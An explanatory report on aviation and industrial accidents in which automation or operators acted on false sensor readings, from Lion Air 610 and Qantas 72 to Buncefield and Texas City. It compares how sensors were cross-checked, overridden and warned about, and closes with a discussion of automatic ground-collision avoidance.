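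On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to The Independent, Indonesian investigators found that the sensor was second-hand, from a supplier in Florida, and that nobody had tested it properly before installation. The captain's control column shook from take-off onwards, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. Once the flaps were up, the automated flight control system MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

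No message identified the faulty vane. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when the two vanes' readings differed, but it did not work on this aircraft. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that crews therefore could not direct maintenance staff to the faulty vane.

The same sensor had set off MCAS the day before. On that flight, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew solve the problem. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and trimmed by hand with a wheel. Their log entries mentioned neither the continuous shaking nor the procedure they had used, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists the omissions from the log among the investigators' nine contributing factors, along with the reliance on one vane.

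Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly afterwards, its left vane reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash, but MCAS had already pushed the nose well down. With the throttles still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

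Boeing had assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not examined the effects of repeated activations. The previous day's rescue shows that a crew could override MCAS completely, but it is weaker evidence that most crews would have, because it depended on a third pilot who had no other duties.

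Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crew. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who identified repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and called the activation unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigators, in a press release from the BEA (2023), said that both agencies had asked in vain for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The Ethiopian investigators also criticized the lack of MCAS documentation for pilots. The NTSB called this misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. However, written information doesn't give pilots practice, and neither side's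 argument establishes how a crew would cope with a shaking column, conflicting instruments and a jammed trim wheel within six minutes.

The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about what happened to the vane. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had broken it off. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Ethiopian report instead proposed an unexplained electrical failure. The dispute makes little difference when assessing the design of MCAS, because either fault left the system acting on one false reading while a correct one was available.

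Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, as Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* recounts. In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared a redesign that compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. Otherwise it acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always weakly enough that a pilot can counter it by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required a working alert for when the vanes disagree, a test of the vanes on every aircraft and simulator training for pilots.

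The comparison does not show which vane is wrong, but that matters little here because the 737 MAX can fly safely without MCAS.

### Qantas 72 and the spikes that passed the filter

The Airbus A330 has three units that supply speed, height and angle of attack, and its flight-control computers compare all three. Despite this comparison, false readings from one unit put a Qantas A330 into two sudden dives off Western Australia on 7 October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), explains how this happened.

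The first unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. Many of them arose when the unit labeled the value of one quantity as another. For most quantities, the flight-control computers used the middle one of the three units' values, which limited the effect of a single faulty unit. For angle of attack, Airbus had chosen the average of units 1 and 2 because of the airflow around the sensors. If the value from either unit differed too much from the other readings, the computers held the previous good value for 1.2 seconds.

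After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next values as valid. A single spike therefore had no effect, but the computers accepted a second spike if it was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Before the first dive, the second spike was 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the correct reading from unit 2 and got 26 degrees, whereas the middle of the three readings would have been correct. They then moved the elevators at the tail to push the nose down, as if the aircraft were about to stall.

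The crew had two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive. The autopilot disconnected, and warnings alternated between the aircraft being too slow and too fast. The captain saw the speed and height fluctuating on one display and turned to the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. Checking independent instruments was a good step, but it could not change the readings that the flight-control computers were using. To do that, the crew would have had to switch off the air-data half of unit 1, but the message on their screen was about a fault in the other half, which measures the aircraft's attitude and motion.

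When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising height. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The ATSB considered it unreasonable to expect the crew to have found the right switch in time and praised how they handled the emergency.

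Airbus issued a procedure for the fault eight days later. On 27 December 2008 the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. Its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check on each angle-of-attack signal. If the signal oscillates or is inconsistent, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

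Airbus engineers had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. They missed it in reviews and simulations because nobody had seen a unit produce repeated spikes. The ATSB thought that systematically testing every type of input would probably have exposed the flaw, especially if the tests had covered the software's transitions between modes.

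### Gazpromavia 9608 and two wrong vanes

Comparing sensors also failed on a Superjet 100 that crashed near Moscow on 12 July 2024, because two of its angle-of-attack sensors were wrong at the same time. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024, lost height* summarises the Russian reports. During a take-off run before maintenance that spring, one sensor's reading suddenly jumped to 7.2 degrees while the other two stayed near zero. The crew switched to the third source of air data and completed the flight safely. Maintenance staff mixed up the plates that fit around the left and right sensors when they later replaced two sensors. Both main air-data systems then read too high.

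The aircraft left the maintenance base with three crew and no passengers. In level flight at 5,000 feet, its nose pointed 5 to 6 degrees above the horizon, but the two systems gave angles of attack of 10 to 11.5 degrees and 11 to 13.5 degrees. In steady level flight, the angle of attack should be about equal to the nose's angle above the horizon, so the readings were roughly twice what they should have been.

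The crew received no message identifying the angle of attack as the problem. Alerts that the air-data sources disagreed, and that the speeds disagreed, came and went about 20 times. The pilots compared their speed displays, found that both showed 190 knots, and continued. A few minutes into the flight, they retracted the last of the flaps and set the autopilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the aircraft descended.

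The first officer pulled the nose up, which disconnected the autopilot. The captain took over and announced "unreliable speed". FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet's behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive* reports the investigators' view that the pilots suspected an airspeed fault because a false angle of attack seemed so improbable. The alert they had seen also suggested an airspeed fault.

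The aircraft accelerated past its limit of 308 knots, so the speed protection raised the nose and opened the speed brakes, panels on the wing that add drag. The speed brakes also reduced lift, so the aircraft needed a higher angle of attack to stay level. The angle-of-attack protection, acting on readings that were already too high, instead pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled their controls fully back, but the elevators did not respond. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off and less than two minutes after the first descent began, killing all three people on board.

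*RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), the case page of the Russian-based Interstate Aviation Committee, dates the final report to 16 July 2025. The Committee attributed the descent to the two protections operating at once. It found that the crew had exceeded the speed limit because the aircraft did not respond as they expected, the angle-of-attack values did not fit the speed, and no procedure covered the situation. Switching to the third source had saved the earlier flight, but it is unclear whether that would have freed the controls with two sensors wrong.

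The manufacturer has since added guidance for pilots to the flight manual. It also told operators to avoid having one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor on the same aircraft. With different mechanics, one person's misunderstanding is less likely to cause more than one sensor to fail.

### Birgenair 301, where the pilots believed the reading too

On Birgenair flight 301, a false airspeed reading misled both the captain and the autopilot, whereas in the accidents above the pilots were trying to stop what the automation was doing, or would have if they had noticed it. The Boeing 757 took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic on 6 February 1996. Investigators concluded that something, probably an insect nest, had blocked the tube that supplied the captain's airspeed indicator.

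An airspeed indicator measures the difference between the pressure of the air pushed into a forward-facing tube and the pressure of the still air outside. A blocked tube traps air at a fixed pressure. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls, the difference grows, and the indicated speed rises even if the aircraft is slowing down.

The captain noticed during the take-off run that the captain's airspeed indicator was not working but carried on, relying on the first officer's. In the climb the captain's indicator appeared to recover, then showed a speed that was much too high. The autopilot, which used the same source, raised the nose to slow the aircraft. The false reading also set off an overspeed warning, and then the control column shook to warn of a stall. The first officer's indicator and the standby indicator both showed that the aircraft was slow. Two messages about the rudder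 and the trim had appeared on the alert screen because the airspeed readings disagreed, but neither mentioned the disagreement. The confused crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft crashed about five minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The captain could have stopped the take-off, and the pilots could have disconnected the autopilot at any time. But being able to override it was of little use while they relied on the same false speed reading as the autopilot.

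### The A320 upset of October 2025

Correct sensor data can also be corrupted inside the computer that uses it. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet, causing minor injuries to 22 people. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* describes a dive of four to five seconds, probably while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer to another. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive.

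Airbus traced the weakness to one version of the computer's software. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that this version was vulnerable to solar flares. On 28 November, the European and US regulators ordered airlines to correct it. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that, within days, fewer than 100 still needed the change.

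According to the newsletter Visual Approach, there was no intense solar radiation on the day of the upset. This weakens the flare explanation but does not rule out a particle strike, since the ATSB noted in the Qantas case that high-energy particles are always present at cruising altitude. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), describes the software design as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as ongoing in January 2026.

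### Sensors, overrides and warnings compared

| Flight | Sensors the automation consulted | How the crew could override it | What the warnings named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | One altimeter of two | Disconnect the autothrottle and add power | Low speed, then a stall |
| Lion Air 610 | One vane of two | Cut power to the stabiliser's motor | A stall; disagreeing speeds and heights |
| Ethiopian 302 | One vane of two | The same, but hand trimming failed at high speed | A stall; disagreeing speeds and heights |
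| Qantas 72 | Three units, one false | Switch off one unit's air data | The right unit, but the wrong half of it |
| Gazpromavia 9608 | Several, two false | No published procedure | Disagreeing air data and speeds |
| Birgenair 301 | One airspeed source of several | Disconnect the autopilot and use another indicator | Rudder and trim; overspeed; then a stall |

Consulting more sensors would have prevented the Turkish, Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, where a correct reading was available from the other side of the aircraft. It was not enough for the A330 or the Superjet. The comparison failed on the Superjet because two sensors gave false readings. The A330 had two good units out of three, and better software would have used them.

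On the 737s, pilots could override the automation with the throttles or by cutting power to a motor. On the A330 and the Superjet, all the pilot's control inputs pass through the same computers that hold the false reading, so pulling harder does not help while a protection is active. The crew need a way to remove the false reading. The A330 had a way to do this, and after Airbus told pilots when to use it, one crew did so in 28 seconds.

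No warning in the table correctly identified the false reading. Several alerted the crew to its consequences, and some of these contradicted each other. A pilot warned that the aircraft is both too fast and too slow can infer that some reading is false, but still has to work out which one, often within a minute or two.

Computers could make some of these inferences themselves. The ATSB listed comparing the angle of attack with the angle of the nose among the features that, in hindsight, could have prevented the Qantas dives or reduced the risk. The same comparison might have exposed the Superjet's readings, which were at least 5 degrees too high for level flight. The check would have to allow for large differences, because the two angles differ whenever an aircraft climbs or descends. The ATSB also cautioned that every added check makes the system more complex and could introduce new design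 errors.

### Faults that caused no accident

Investigators know far less about the flights on which the same faults did no harm. In September 2006, the unit that later failed on Qantas 72 sent data spikes for 30 minutes on the same aircraft without affecting its flight path. The crew switched the unit off, maintenance staff found it working normally, and nobody investigated further. The ATSB thought this reasonable at the time.

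Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters. Recorded flight data showed that false heights were much more common than pilots' reports suggested. Two similar incidents had occurred shortly before the accident, but the pilots had not reported them because the fault did not recur on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Boeing received about 13,000 reports a year on this generation of 737, but very few concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic systems, so Boeing based its estimate of the risk on incomplete figures.

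The Qantas dives were the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours. The ATSB found this acceptable for a hazard of that severity, for which the upper limit was 10 in 100 million hours. But with only one event, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 20 in 100 million hours, and its upper end is twice the limit. The rate also does not show whether the protection was worth having, because it leaves out any stalls that the same software prevented.

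## Industrial accidents caused by false levels, pressures and valve signals

The five industrial accidents below differ from several of the aircraft accidents, in which pilots struggled against automation that was acting on a false reading. Automatic equipment also acted on false readings in the Merrimack Valley gas explosions and at the Taum Sauk reservoir, but no operator was trying to stop it. At Three Mile Island, Texas City and Buncefield, the people in charge relied on a misleading instrument. The operators at Three Mile Island also overrode automatic equipment that was working correctly.

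| Accident | What the instruments showed | Actual condition | Who acted on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Falling gas pressure | Pressure far above normal | Automatic regulators |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Water 3 feet below the top of the wall | Water running over the wall | Automatic pump controls and a remote operator |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A signal telling a valve to close | Valve open | Operators |
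| Texas City, 2005 | About 8 feet of liquid in a tower | About 158 feet | Operators |
| Buncefield, 2005 | A steady petrol level | Tank filling, then overflowing | Operators |

### Merrimack Valley: pressure from an abandoned main

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure mains under Lawrence, Andover and North Andover in Massachusetts. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent 22 to hospital. The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) traces the accident to two small pipes that the gas company had left connected to the wrong main.

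Fourteen regulator stations fed the network, each reducing the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi. A regulator is a valve that opens further when the pressure in the main beyond it falls and closes when it rises. It senses that pressure through a small pipe called a sensing line. Each station had two regulators in series, so that the second could limit the pressure if the first failed.

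Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the old main. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew working half a mile away closed off the old main, as its instructions required. Its pressure began to fall, and the regulators opened to restore it. But the gas they let through went into the new main, so the pressure in the sensing lines kept falling until both valves were fully open. Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with either regulator. The second regulator gave no protection because the same mistake had disabled both, which is known as a common-cause failure.

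While the regulators were using a false reading, correct readings were available elsewhere. Within minutes, the crew saw the gauge on the new main rise above the expected pressure. In Columbus, Ohio, the monitoring centre of the parent company, NiSource, recorded a sudden rise at 3:57 p.m. and received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04, when the pressure was a quarter above normal. The controller called a technician two minutes later but could not close a valve from Ohio. At about 4:30, a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them down.

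In 2015 NiSource had warned staff that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open and could cause a catastrophe. But the precautions in that notice applied only to digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. In 2016 a construction manager mentioned in an email that the sensing lines would eventually have to be moved, but nobody issued a work order. The department that maintained the regulators did not sign the project's review forms, which did not require its signature.

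NiSource partly blamed a long delay, during which nearly all the staff who knew about the sensing lines left the project. The NTSB rejected this explanation. The work order had never included the lines, so carrying it out two years earlier would have had the same result. A nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

The Winthrop Avenue station had complied with the federal rules. The NTSB therefore asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat. The NTSB also told NiSource to monitor the pressure continuously during such work and to be ready at critical points to shut off the gas immediately. NiSource mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and began fitting automatic pressure controls and remote monitors to every low-pressure network.

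### Taum Sauk: level sensors that had come loose

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand for electricity was low and released it through turbines when demand was high. A rockfill bank topped by a 10-foot concrete wall surrounded the reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so water would go over the wall if the pumps ran too long, as happened before dawn on 14 December 2005. The bank gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that more than a billion gallons poured down the mountain, knocking a house off its foundation and injuring three children.

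The reservoir's sensors sat deep in the water and measured its pressure. The control system used the pressure to calculate the depth of water above the sensors, then added the sensors' height to get the water level. In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with plastic to reduce leaks and installed new sensors. It put the sensors in pipes but did not bolt the pipes to the concrete, to avoid piercing the liner.

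Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, concluded that currents from the pumps had probably bent these pipes and pulled the sensors upward. They wrote as an independent panel for the dam's regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A sensor that has risen 4 feet has 4 feet less water above it, so the calculated level is 4 feet too low. Testing the sensor in a workshop would not reveal this error, because the sensor measures pressure correctly and only its assumed position is wrong.

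On 25 September, wind from the remains of a hurricane drove waves over the wall. Two days later, employees climbed onto their vehicle and saw the water within 4 inches of the top, although the controls had shown it a foot below the wall's lowest point. One of the three sensors read a foot higher than the other two. Although the water had just been seen to be higher than the display showed, the staff removed this highest reading from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

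According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), in early October employees found the sensor pipes loose, and AmerenUE set the pumps to stop 2 feet lower. A fixed margin can compensate for a constant error, but the sensors' error was growing.

By 13 December the error had reached about 4 feet. A separate pressure gauge at the power station could indicate the reservoir level when the water was still. It had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors the previous winter, but that morning it read 4.2 feet higher than they did, and the difference was the same an hour and a half later. Staff did not use this gauge to control the pumps because it was less precise and moving water disturbed it. Neither drawback explains a steady 4.2-foot difference between instruments that used to agree. That night, with both pumps running, the displayed level stayed flat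 for about 12 minutes when it should have risen 2 feet. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising with the water.

At 4:39 a.m. the controls stopped the first pump. At 5:15 a remote operator stopped the second by hand, when the displayed water level was 1,593.7 feet above sea level. The actual level had probably reached about 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest part of the wall at 1,597.0 feet. The automatic cut-off, which relied on the same false reading, would have stopped the pump about five minutes later, at a displayed level of 1,594 feet.

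Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. They worked when staff tested them in 2004, but someone later raised them. After the accident, investigators found the upper probe at 1,597.7 feet, higher than 33 of the wall's sections. Staff had also changed the control logic so that both probes, rather than either one, had to be wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. As a result, water would overflow the wall before the backup could stop the pumps. One employee wrote in an email that staff had chosen the probes' height to keep ordinary waves from causing needless stops.

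Hendron and colleagues also found that a programming error had disabled the probes' stop signal for one of the pumps. Their report is inconsistent about which pump ran last, but the conclusion holds either way because the probes were too high to send the signal in time.

Managers had reasons to keep the reservoir full. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* reports that the superintendent felt pressure from the company because lowering the water level in October had reduced power production. It also reports that nobody was on site at night. After the liner went in, AmerenUE reduced the minimum gap between the water and the lowest part of the wall from 2 feet to 1 foot, even though it rarely checked the level by eye.

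The panel listed the missing spillway among the main causes and said that a spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. It expected FERC to apply these findings to other pumped-storage reservoirs without spillways. A spillway does not depend on sensor readings, so it still works when a sensor comes loose.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

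At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the supply of water that carries heat away from its cooling circuit. Pressure in the circuit rose, a relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by John Kemeny, found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve was closed. The commission also notes that the plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

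Emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the reactor. Water was also surging towards the open valve on top of a vessel called the pressurizer, so the level gauge on that vessel read high. The operators concluded that the cooling circuit was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was in fact losing water, and part of its core melted.

Other instruments gave better information. BTW Media lists a hot pipe downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the reactor building, water collecting in its sump, and falling pressure in the cooling circuit. Together these pointed to a leak, but the operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to close a second valve that stopped it. The hot pipe was weaker evidence than it seems, because a small leak had been warming it before the accident. The operators had also never been specifically trained in the dangers of water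 boiling in the core, so they struggled to explain a high level in one vessel while pressure fell throughout the circuit. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists an excess of alarms among the root causes.

The operators also missed correct indicators. Backup pumps were running to replace the lost water supply, but closed valves blocked the flow. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. Physics Today quotes the Commission's finding that a yellow maintenance tag covered one light and that nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes. According to IChemE, the backup failed because staff had not correctly reset a valve after a test a few days earlier.

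The President's Commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident and that the operators' mistakes turned a minor incident into a major one. It also found that their training had left them unprepared. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the misleading light would have done much less harm. US regulators later required nuclear plants to show the actual position of these relief valves.

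### Texas City: a level transmitter outside its range

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. They pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At about 1:20 p.m., according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, liquid and vapour burst from a vent stack and exploded. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, many of them in or near work trailers, one of which was 121 feet from the stack.

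The level transmitter covered only a few feet near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. As the liquid warmed, it became less dense, and the displayed level fell. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the display showed about 8 feet and falling while the true level rose to about 158 feet.

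Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the problem, but the control screen did not show the two flows together or calculate how much liquid the tower held. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The operators could not check the level by eye because the glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read.

The CSB found that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning, and that BP should not have started the unit. High liquid levels had occurred in earlier start-ups, which probably made this one seem less unusual.

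BP put more weight on its employees' actions. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company found staff had overfilled the tower because they did not follow procedures. According to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*, BP had dismissed several employees. Draining the tower as the procedure required would probably have prevented the accident, whatever the gauge showed. But because the instruments were faulty, the operators lacked the information they needed to notice their mistake, and BP had allowed the start-up with those instruments in place. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the disaster to failings throughout the corporation.

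A separate panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined safety at BP's American refineries. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the panel stressed that protection should not depend on operators responding to alarms and overfill protection should be independent of the instruments used for normal operation. The Buncefield accident, nine months after Texas City, showed why that independence has to be maintained.

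### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the top of the tank, and at about 6:01 the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

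The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, but the frozen gauge had disabled all three alarms that used its reading. The supervisors could have noticed that the reading had stopped changing during the two and a half hours before the overflow, but their only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack.

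A steady level reading is suspicious only to someone who knows that fuel is entering the tank. The COMAH Competent Authority found evidence that the depot's supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Operators elsewhere controlled the pipeline feeding Tank 912, and the supervisors had no display of its flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without their knowledge.

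The Joint Research Centre reports that staff had not correctly set up the gauging system's alarm for unexpected level movements in Tank 912. The Competent Authority instead describes the alarm as a feature of later versions of the system, to which the depot could have upgraded. In both accounts, the depot was not using the alarm, which could have exposed the stuck gauge.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor. Nobody found the cause. The failures did not appear in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

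Tank 912 also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded an alarm. If the tank's floating lid rose high enough, it would lift a weight and activate the switch. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever, which produced the same signal. The lever also had a lower position, for use on switches installed to detect low levels. That position disabled a switch installed to detect high levels.

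A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the correct position between tests. The contractor's staff thought it was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. A technician could leave the lever in the lower position after a test, or the lever could fall there later. The switch could therefore pass every test and still be disabled when the tank overflowed.

The supervisors' screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Some supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button.

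At Buncefield, a working automatic shutdown would have protected the supervisors from the false reading. After the accident, the manufacturer of the shutdown switch added a pin to stop its lever from dropping into the lower position. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel from escaping from tanks.

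### Faults that recurred

In three of the accidents, the misleading device responded correctly to what it was connected to. The Merrimack Valley regulators sensed the pressure in their lines, the Taum Sauk sensors measured the water above them, and the light at Three Mile Island showed that a command had been sent. A more accurate device of the same kind would not have helped in any of these cases. Engineers also have to check that the instrument measures the quantity operators need to know, for example by putting a position sensor on the valve itself or comparing the water level with a mark on the wall.

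At Buncefield, nobody had tested the emergency stop button, and testing the high-level switch could leave it disabled. At Taum Sauk, staff tested the backup probes but then changed their height and logic. A successful test shows only that the equipment worked at that time and in that configuration, so staff need to confirm that the equipment is back in service afterwards and test it again after any change.

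Changes to a plant can also make a good sensor misleading. At Merrimack Valley the company replaced the main but left the sensing lines on the old one, and at Taum Sauk the liner led to the sensors being attached less securely. Engineers use a procedure called management of change to find such effects before work begins. The NTSB urged NiSource to apply it to all changes, and the Competent Authority found that the Buncefield operator had not used it when replacing the high-level switch in 2004. The review should identify every instrument and automatic control that depends on the part being changed, including those far from the work site.

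Intruders can also falsify a plant's displays deliberately, so a check that uses the same network may show the same false values.

Staff at Taum Sauk and Buncefield had noticed faults in their instruments well before the accidents, but kept using them with temporary fixes. Those fixes seemed to work because the Buncefield gauge had stuck repeatedly without causing an overflow, and the lower pump settings at Taum Sauk had kept the water in the reservoir for two months. An uneventful period is weak evidence that a fix is safe, especially if nobody is measuring whether the error is growing.

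## Service records: when automation was right and when people were

Accident reports are poor evidence of how often automation or people are right, because usually nobody writes a report when a warning saves a crew or an operator correctly ignores a false alarm.

### The missing denominator

Suppose that pilots and a warning system disagree 1,000 times, that the system is right in 990 of these cases, and that acting on the wrong judgement always causes an accident. The number of accidents then depends on what the pilots usually do:

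| What the pilots do | Accidents from obeying a wrong system | Accidents from overriding a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 10 | 0 |
| Obey half the time, at random | 5 | 495 |
| Always override | 0 | 990 |

The system is equally good in every row. But if the pilots always obey, investigators will find ten accidents and blame the system for all of them. A reader of those ten reports might advise pilots to trust their own judgement, but following that advice would have caused 990 accidents.

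To compare how often the system and the pilots were right, an analyst needs to know how many times they disagreed. Airlines and plants seldom record this number because a disagreement that ends well leaves little trace. Dividing accidents by flights answers a different question. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. This rate shows that flying is very safe, but it cannot show whether pilots should obey a particular warning, since on most flights that warning never sounded.

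### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents and 24 deaths in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004. Earlier warning systems had not solved the problem, partly because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

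The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, takes control instead. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, and starts a recovery at the last instant. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

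Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers ranked three principles. In order of priority, the system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and if it kept interrupting them, they would soon do so and lose its protection.

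To decide when the system should act, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they felt they had to, and rate their anxiety. This showed how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. If pilots accept a recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, but no earlier, the budget is 1.5 seconds. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the system gets close to acting.

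The pilot can also override a recovery, according to the manufacturer's account in Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020). The system needs no approval to begin a recovery, so it still works if the pilot is unconscious.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 ÷ 1,670, or 1 in 560. The true limit is probably higher, because the roughly 16 recoveries on each flight may not be independent and test flying differs from combat training.

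AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one of the clearest cases, in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the F-16 upright. Some other saves are less certain because a conscious pilot might have recovered unaided.

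The number of saves is plausible given the old accident record, which averages about 2.6 crashes a year. The system had ten confirmed saves in its first six years, while the Air Force was still fitting it to aircraft. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design target based on past accidents.

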